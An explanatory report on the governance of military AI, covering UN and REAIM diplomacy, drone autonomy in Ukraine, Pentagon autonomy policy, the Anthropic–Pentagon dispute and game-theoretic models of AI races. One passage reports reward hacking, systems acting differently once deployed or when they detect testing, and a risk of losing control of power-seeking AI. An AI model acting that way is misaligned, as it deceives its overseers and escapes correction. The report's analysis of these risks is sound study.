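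No government appears to have issued an invitation like Canada's or Norway's in the days after the review conference ended on 21 November 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes the personal view of Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly ready to pursue them elsewhere if the CCW stays blocked. Whether they start a process like Norway's Oslo Process will depend on what the 2027–2028 talks produce and on whether the majority is willing to act.

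The new mandate has probably postponed that decision. Canada and Norway could point to a forum that had refused to act, but a government that left the CCW now would have to explain why it could not wait until 2028. No state rejected the mandate, although Stop Killer Robots had urged states before the conference to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

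### Declarations that governments can sign and leave

Voluntary declarations require no negotiation with unwilling states and no ratification. The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. About 30 other governments endorsed it at first, and the total was close to 60 by late 2024. Russia and China were not among them. Endorsing governments agree to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and to train the people who operate it. They also promise safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration covers military AI in general, including the decision-support systems that the expert group's definition leaves out.

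The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies and researchers attend alongside governments. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, compares the three outcome documents:

| Summit | Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
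| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on 5 February, 40 by 26 February, 45 by early July | No | No |

The first count for A Coruña comes from a Reuters story in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), and the last from the Spanish foreign ministry's list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The later signatures narrow the gap with The Hague but leave the total well below Seoul's. Eighty-five states attended the summit, and by July only about half as many had endorsed the declaration.

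### Human responsibility in "Pathways to Action"

The governments that endorsed the REAIM document agreed that states and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility for military AI. They committed to avoid "accountability gaps", encourage clear chains of command, and consider measures such as digital forensics and after-action reviews. They also agreed to keep audit trails so that investigators can trace and explain what a system did. Seven months later, negotiators in Geneva dropped traceability and explainability while seeking consensus. The REAIM document, endorsed in A Coruña, did not need consensus because governments that objected to these provisions could decline to sign.

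Under the text, decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The degree of human involvement should depend on the setting, the task, the technology and the people, including their training and fatigue. A tired officer approving every building on a computer's list within seconds would be a problem under this standard.

But the document does not contain the phrase "human control". The endorsing states promise that a person will be accountable for a decision, but not that a person could have changed it. They also set no minimum level of human involvement, saying only that it "should be appropriate", which leaves armed forces as much discretion as the US formula on human judgement does.

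The summit also left out three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear launch decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help states build their knowledge. RSIS finds the omissions unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and new institutions cost money.

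### Why Washington and Beijing stayed out

Neither the Reuters story nor RSIS cites an official explanation from either government. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. RSIS also points to worsening relations between Washington and Beijing, and to months of momentum lost when the summit was delayed from 2025 to 2026.

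These reasons explain a smaller turnout better than they explain the two absences. For the United States, the voting record suggests a broader change of policy. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that Washington and Moscow both opposed a First Committee resolution on military AI in November 2025, though it did little more than arrange informal discussions. The full General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and China neither opposed it nor abstained. China had also signed in The Hague. It may therefore object less to discussing military AI than to doing so at summits run by American allies, but this is a guess.

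### Do voluntary norms build practice or replace law?

Supporters of declarations say that armies can adopt legal reviews, audit trails and better training now, and that a treaty can follow once these are routine. REAIM has had some influence of this kind. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on military AI, and RSIS regards these as a way of taking the summits' ideas to more states. According to the United Nations transcript, the 2025 text had 63 co-sponsors when the Dutch delegate presented it, more than the number of states that endorsed "Pathways to Action". It is much harder to tell whether any army has changed its practices, because the endorsing states do not have to report on their progress and share information only "where consistent with national security".

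The list of endorsers of "Pathways to Action" only partly supports critics' fear that governments sign declarations to avoid treaties. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama all endorsed it, but in Geneva in November they still asked for a binding protocol within a year. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also endorsed it, and reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement there. Signing does not seem to have changed what either group wanted.

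The US position is harder to defend. In November 2026 the United States argued for a non-binding document on autonomous weapons instead of a protocol, but nine months earlier it had declined to endorse REAIM's non-binding document on military AI, though it had supported the previous two. It may have objected to particular passages or to the other signatories, and it could still keep to its own 2023 declaration. Yet the episode shows how easily states can abandon voluntary norms, which is the main weakness of such norms. The United States could drop out of REAIM by not signing, whereas the five states that abandoned the mine ban had to notify the UN and wait six months for their withdrawal to take effect.

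## How military competition erodes human control

While diplomats argued over wording, armed forces faced practical problems that made it hard to keep a person in charge of each attack. A jammer might cut the operator's radio link, a target might be in range for only a few seconds, or a unit might have more drones than pilots. In each case, software can take over part of the work, and commanders have another reason to accept it if they expect the enemy to use it.

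### When the radio link fails

Pilots have steered most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, watching video from the drone until impact. Jammers block the signal, and hills or trees can cut it in the last few hundred metres. Developers have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it if the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from almost seven to fewer than two.

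With terminal guidance, a person still picks the target. People apparently also picked the targets when Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with drones it had smuggled into Russia on trucks. The service said that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route using AI, and that their warheads went off automatically at the designated target. Under the expert group's definition, these drones would probably not count as autonomous weapons, because people had chosen the specific targets, although the service is the only source for what the software did.

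Russia's V2U drone may go further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a small onboard computer and a camera. If so, it meets the definition. But the agency belongs to Russia's enemy, and a captured computer can show what a drone could do but not what it did in a particular attack. NPR reported in November 2026 that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, whereas *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls autonomous drones an important feature of the war in Ukraine. Some of this disagreement is probably about words, since either description could fit a drone that finishes an attack by itself after a pilot has chosen the target.

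Both sides can keep control of drones despite jamming by flying models that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Autonomy has fewer such limits, which makes it more attractive for long-range attacks, where the situation is also most likely to change after launch.

### Less time for each decision

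In 2025 Ukrainian developers presented Sky Sentinel, an automated gun turret for shooting down the Shahed drones that Russia sends against cities. They said it finds, tracks and fires at targets with minimal human involvement, and that a prototype had shot down several. It is less clear whether a person must approve each burst. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 50 metres a second, so a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres would have about 30 seconds to hit it. That is long enough for a person to approve firing, though aiming by hand would be difficult. The drone's speed is therefore a good reason to automate the aiming, but it is a weaker reason to automate the decision to fire than it would be for a ship's gun facing a faster missile.

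AI can also speed up preparation for a strike. According to Jungherr and colleagues, the United States reportedly used AI to select targets for its 2026 air strikes on Iran, and reports credited the technology with letting it hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. There were also reports of civilian casualties. Fox News reported that the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions. That statement leaves out how long they had to decide and how often they rejected a proposal.

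If ten officers work around the clock to check 1,000 proposed targets a day, they can spend about 14 minutes on each. If better software proposes 5,000 targets a day and the staff stays the same, they have less than three minutes for each. These numbers are illustrative, but in 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said that in Gaza they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently.

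None of this falls under the expert group's definition, because a person formally makes the decision. An army can therefore lose much of its human control without deploying any autonomous weapons.

### More drones than pilots

Ukraine is short of soldiers, so software that lets a few people run many drones is valuable there. By September 2025, some Ukrainian units were using a program from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones. People chose the target area, and the software determined which drones would strike and when. An officer said an attack took three people instead of nine. Whether such a group counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether the crew chose a particular position to strike or only an area for the drones to search for targets.

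The United States has similar ambitions on a larger scale. In 2023 the Defense Department started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive drones within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that the programme posed immense technological and personnel challenges. A force of 1,000 drones needs 1,000 pilots if each flies one, but only 50 operators if each supervises 20. Each drone then gets an average of three seconds of attention a minute, so supervision can become nominal without anyone deciding to remove the operator.

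On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defence, announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare. The command is meant to help with a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later, the officials in charge of the project set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

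### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, sets its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. It issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and realistic testing by developers. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described procedures that ensure weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and let people stop them.

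According to the Department of Defense, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless it is exempt. The exemptions include supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks, such as Phalanx, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to comment when asked about specific weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often officials have used the review, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon.

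President Trump ordered an update to the directive in a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026. The memorandum set a 90-day deadline, followed by annual reviews (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. Gallego had asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, reports that Gallego also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which the directive's review of autonomous weapons does not cover if a person selects the target.

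A revision could be less drastic than Gallego feared. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need only an update, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### "Speed wins"

The department could also weaken the directive in practice without rewriting it. In a memo of 9 January 2026 setting out his AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

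Hegseth listed testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to rapid deployment, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board could in principle waive its testing rules. It isn't publicly known whether it has waived any. Hegseth also ordered officials to measure how quickly projects deploy AI and how much people use it, but did not ask them to measure how well people control it. This gives programme managers who want a good monthly report a clear reason to treat long tests as delays.

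This approach has some justification, since slow procurement can leave soldiers with worse equipment than the enemy's, and some rules survive only because nobody has reviewed them. Hegseth's comparison of risks may well be right for software that schedules repairs, but he applied it to military AI in general, and imperfect alignment is much more dangerous in a weapon that picks its own targets.

Congress may put some of the rules beyond the board's control. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposals for the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, they would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill also refers to human judgement but does not specify what that would involve.

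### China and Russia

Neither China nor Russia appears to have published anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09. In its 2019 defence white paper, China predicted a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare. Its military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles, though a parade does not show how much these machines can do without an operator. In Geneva, China accepts highly autonomous weapons that people can control and suspend, but it has not publicly explained how its armed forces test for this.

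In November 2025, Russia announced a separate branch of its forces for uncrewed systems. If Ukraine's account of the V2U drone is correct, the human control Russia endorses in Geneva seems to allow a drone to choose among targets after launch. Russia could answer that a commander controls the weapon by deciding where to send it.

This secrecy adds to the pressure on the United States. American planners cannot check how autonomously Chinese or Russian weapons operate, so they assume the worst to be cautious, and Chinese and Russian planners can read Hegseth's memo. Public opinion may not restrain planners much. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. Of six military uses of AI, respondents in every country supported fully autonomous lethal force least. But people who saw greater risks in AI tended to support its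 military use more, perhaps because they considered it a strategic necessity.

### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the US government's demand for unrestricted military AI led to a public dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

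In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave it three days to agree and warned that, if it refused, he might label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

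Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to using current AI models in fully autonomous weapons because the models were not reliable enough and proper safeguards did not exist. But he called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help with research to improve reliability.

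On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though some had six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company and designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The department's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during operations and had sought a role in approving those operations. He later explained that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

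Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had used two different laws:

- **California:** Lin blocked the government's measures provisionally in March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, that Anthropic had not received due process, and that the designation exceeded the law behind it. She added that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.
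- **Washington, DC:** A federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it. Anthropic has so far defeated the wider bans but not the second designation, which can still keep it out of sensitive defence contracts.

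Anthropic had cited its model's unpredictability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, but judges in Washington treated it as a reason to let the government exclude the company as a supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the government remained concerned "that the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

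### Can suppliers set the limits?

A supplier can act much faster than a treaty conference. Anthropic could write its restrictions without anyone else's agreement, and they applied to the American armed forces, which are not bound by any treaty on autonomous weapons. The restrictions were also more specific than most of the language in the September 2026 report.

But Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it depended on the department's honesty. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the department can buy from other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the talks collapsed. Trump's June memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against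 its policy.

One company's refusal also does not affect most weapons. A drone can recognise trucks using a small vision program on an onboard computer, without a large language model. Amodei's objection concerned reliability, so Anthropic might drop it once models improve, but the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would still apply.

Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. There is also a democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. This is a good argument against letting companies make the rules permanently, but a less persuasive defence of "any lawful use", because a contract on those terms permits nearly everything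 that the Geneva talks have failed to restrict.

The government's response may do more to discourage other suppliers from refusing Pentagon demands than the court rulings do to encourage them. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the appeals ruling leaves companies at risk of punishment if they refuse. A smaller firm with one main customer could hardly take that risk.

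### The case for autonomy

Supporters argue that autonomous weapons can save lives, and parts of the argument have good evidence. Sky Sentinel protects people in cities from incoming weapons, and its targets carry no crew. With higher hit rates, fewer drones miss and explode elsewhere, and pilots, whom the enemy hunts, have to launch fewer attacks.

Machines can also replace soldiers in dangerous assaults. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. However, people controlled those machines remotely, so the operation is evidence for keeping soldiers at a distance, which doesn't require autonomy. Autonomy adds protection mainly when the control link fails or there are too few operators.

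Human judgement is fallible too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake by soldiers but still argues for keeping human judgement in war. His US Ranger platoon fought for 27 hours in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Software does not get tired or frightened, and a weapon that risks no soldier can wait longer before it fires. But soldiers can recognise a situation that nobody planned for, and one soldier's mistake does not repeat in every other unit, as a software error can.

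The evidence is weakest on the most disputed question, whether software can choose the right targets. A hit rate of 75% measures how often drones reach targets that a person has marked, so it doesn't show whether software would have marked the right ones. To find out, researchers would have to compare autonomous weapons with soldiers on the same targets, among civilians and against an enemy who tries to deceive both. No armed force appears to have published such a comparison.

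Greater accuracy might not reduce total harm. If people wrongly choose 4% of targets and carry out 100 strikes, four strikes go wrong. If software halves the error rate but allows 300 strikes in the same time, six go wrong. The extra strikes might shorten the war and save lives overall, but a commander can't show that by citing only the lower error rate.

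## Why the competition for AI dominance feeds itself

The United States and China can each speed up their work on military AI out of caution, even if neither wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they take similar steps. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Britain, by contrast, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and any navy large enough for that could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade.

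### When arming for safety is dangerous

The dilemma is worse in some periods than in others, and Jervis traces the difference to two conditions. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence does, a state can make up for a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own. For example, if one side adds 100 missiles and each response is half the size of the one before, the two sides will add about 200 missiles in total before stopping. If attack has the advantage and each response has to be a tenth larger than the one before, they will keep building until they run out of money. An advantage for attack also gives both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis.

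The other condition is whether a state's neighbours can tell its defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fort cannot march, so a country that relies on forts threatens nobody much. When the two kinds of preparation look different, peaceful governments can recognise each other, and they get some warning if one of them starts preparing to attack. Combining the conditions gives four situations:

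| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparations look alike | Arms races, and crises that easily become wars | A milder security dilemma |
| Preparations look different | Aggression is possible, but with warning | Little danger |

Jervis places Europe before 1914 close to the top left. Its leaders expected short wars that the attacker would win. This belief about military technology caused much of the damage, and trench warfare soon proved it wrong.

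Nuclear weapons had the opposite effect, even though nobody can defend a city against them. A country whose missiles are hidden in submarines can retaliate after any attack, so it does not have to match every missile its rival builds.

### How AI fares on both tests

Most of the argument over whether AI favours attackers concerns computer networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) leans towards the view that it does, because attackers need only one weakness and many organisations neglect even basic security. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will gain only in the short term, because AI makes their operations more efficient but not more effective. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes a finding by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides spend little, and defenders when both spend a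 lot. A small hospital would then be in more danger and a well-funded military network perhaps in less, so both predictions could be right about different targets.

The balance looks worse in biology, where a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Analysts disagree about whether AI could ever find the submarines that nuclear deterrence depends on. Jervis's first question has no single answer for AI as a whole, and a cautious government will probably plan for the worse answer.

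It is hard to tell whether a rival's AI is meant for attack, defence or civilian use. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes advanced AI as generally neutral between attack and defence. A program that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's computers. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are being used to design medicines or plan air strikes. An Oxford thesis, *Dual-use security dilemma and the U.S.-China AI technology race*, argues that governments take competitive measures as a precaution when they cannot tell military from civilian uses.

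Ordinary commerce can therefore look like mobilisation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers treated a private firm's success as an extension of American state power when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go. Jervis thought that when weapons look alike, a rival's level of arms spending still gives a clue to its intentions. Much of the relevant spending on AI is civilian, so that clue is hard to interpret.

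AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, and its column probably varies by field. Patell and Guest add that a lasting, decisive advantage from AI may not be technically possible. But a government that believes its rival is about to gain one could still take extreme measures to prevent it, just as Europe's leaders acted on a false belief in 1914.

### A model of cutting corners

The security dilemma explains why states compete, but a race can also make them careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a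 disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that everyone's capabilities are known and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower gains nothing by undercutting the leader if

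s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps it in first place, which is s = min(1, Δ/e). With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, it chooses s = 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead and technology, it can choose s = 0.5 if e is 0.4, and can take every precaution if e is 0.2 or less.

The teams could reach this point by small steps. If the lead is 0.2, e is 0.4 and both teams begin with full precautions, the leader's victory would be worth 0.6 to the follower. But the follower can get almost 0.8 by cutting its safety level to just under 0.8 and winning. The leader then trims its precautions slightly to regain first place, and the follower cuts again. They stop when the leader reaches 0.5, because the follower would have to drop to 0.3 to win, which is no better for it than losing. Competing has reduced the leader's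 expected payoff from 1 to 0.5 and the follower's from 0.6 to 0.3.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster risk if everyone knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
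| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them, and, more surprisingly, when teams know more about each other's progress. A leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Without that knowledge, it has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average.

### What the model leaves out

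The teams in this model cannot invest in more capability, steal or sabotage a rival's work, pause, or sign an agreement. Precautions always slow a team down, although in reality a more reliable system may also be more useful. All the teams agree on how dangerous the technology is, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. The model also excludes enmities above 1, which would describe a government that prefers a disaster to its rival's victory.

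Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each will pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less than a rival's victory, both race, especially when they are almost level. At levels of fear between these two, either each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, or the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. In the older model, greater fear of catastrophe lowers e, which compares a rival's victory with a disaster, so rivals could become more careful without liking each other any better.

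The finding about knowledge depends on each team choosing only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high, and in the middle range either outcome can last. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model seems closer to the position of two governments that watch each other for years, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China.

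Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing might shorten AI development. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a common rule set their pace to suit their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. Gan assumed the 75%, taking it from another scenario, so the comparison is more informative than either number alone. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears.

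There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more, but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose unsafe moves, and neither did their general attitude to risk. Players tended to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. They also seemed to take more risks when they fell behind, though the evidence for that was weaker. These last two analyses were not planned in advance, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how governments behave when they face a shared disaster.

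### Defeat, war and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. The country might lose the race. It might end up in a war, as AI speeds up military decisions and each side becomes unsure of the other's strength. Or people might lose control of the AI, whichever country built it.

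On its own, the first danger is a weak argument against racing, because a country can also lose by not racing. The argument is stronger if China is not yet trying to build superintelligence and an American race to build it would persuade China to start, because the United States would then have created the rival it feared.

Humans could lose control of AI whichever country wins the race. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Systems may also behave differently once they are in use, and some can already detect when they are being tested. Solving these problems takes time, and a race leaves developers less of it. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to draw resources away from safety research and make it much harder for the two countries to work on the problem together. They also expect more secrecy, which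 would hamper public debate about the risks. The outcome for everyone could then depend on the least cautious developer.

They do not claim that this will happen. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Even a modest probability matters, because the winner would suffer along with the loser, and no later government could correct the mistake.

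### The case for racing

Restraint is safe only for a country that would remain secure if its rivals cheated. Jervis illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be secure even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Supporters answered that in that case "catastrophe becomes all but certain". AI may leave less room for error than the bomb did, since a country with slightly better AI could use it to speed up its research and turn a small lead into a large one. A government that keeps up can at least protect its networks and deter a rival from using AI to coerce it.

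Some Americans also doubt that China would keep an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, argues that Beijing wants international limits on AI because it intends to break them while American law holds American companies to them (NIPP, 2026). It adds that China knows it is behind. This weakens its argument, because a country that is behind would gain from limits even if everyone obeyed them, so China's interest in an agreement does not show that it plans to cheat. The worry is still reasonable as long as nobody can check whether China is complying.

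The competing states' values also matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Jervis pays close attention to misunderstanding, but one of his warnings supports the hawks. British leaders in the 1930s were so conscious of how insecurity had led to the previous war that they treated Hitler as if he had only limited grievances.

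Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to take extra precautions, whereas one that is level with its rival cannot. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, since the leader's safety level, s, equals its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e) and so rises with the lead. But racing lengthens the lead only if the rival fails to keep pace, and measures that hold the rival back may also increase enmity. If they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, s stays at 0.5. The leader also has to choose to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would, and they doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States pulled ahead.

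The case for racing therefore gives a country much stronger reason to avoid falling far behind than to reach superintelligence as fast as possible, because moving that fast uses up the time its lead was supposed to provide.

### Are the two powers racing?

American officials talk as if they were in a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

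It is less clear what officials think the race is for. The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", so a promise to lead in it may have nothing to do with machines more intelligent than people. Another NIPP paper criticizes the 2025 plan for mentioning China only twice, and the National Security Strategy of November 2025 for stressing economic competition. The institute wants a tougher line on China, so it has an obvious reason to complain, but its observation suggests that policy has focused less on a race to superintelligence than the slogans imply.

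Xi has repeatedly called for faster adoption of military AI. Qi (2026), at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both countries regard AI as key to the future balance of military power. But Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies, which benefit from lighter regulation if politicians believe the story.

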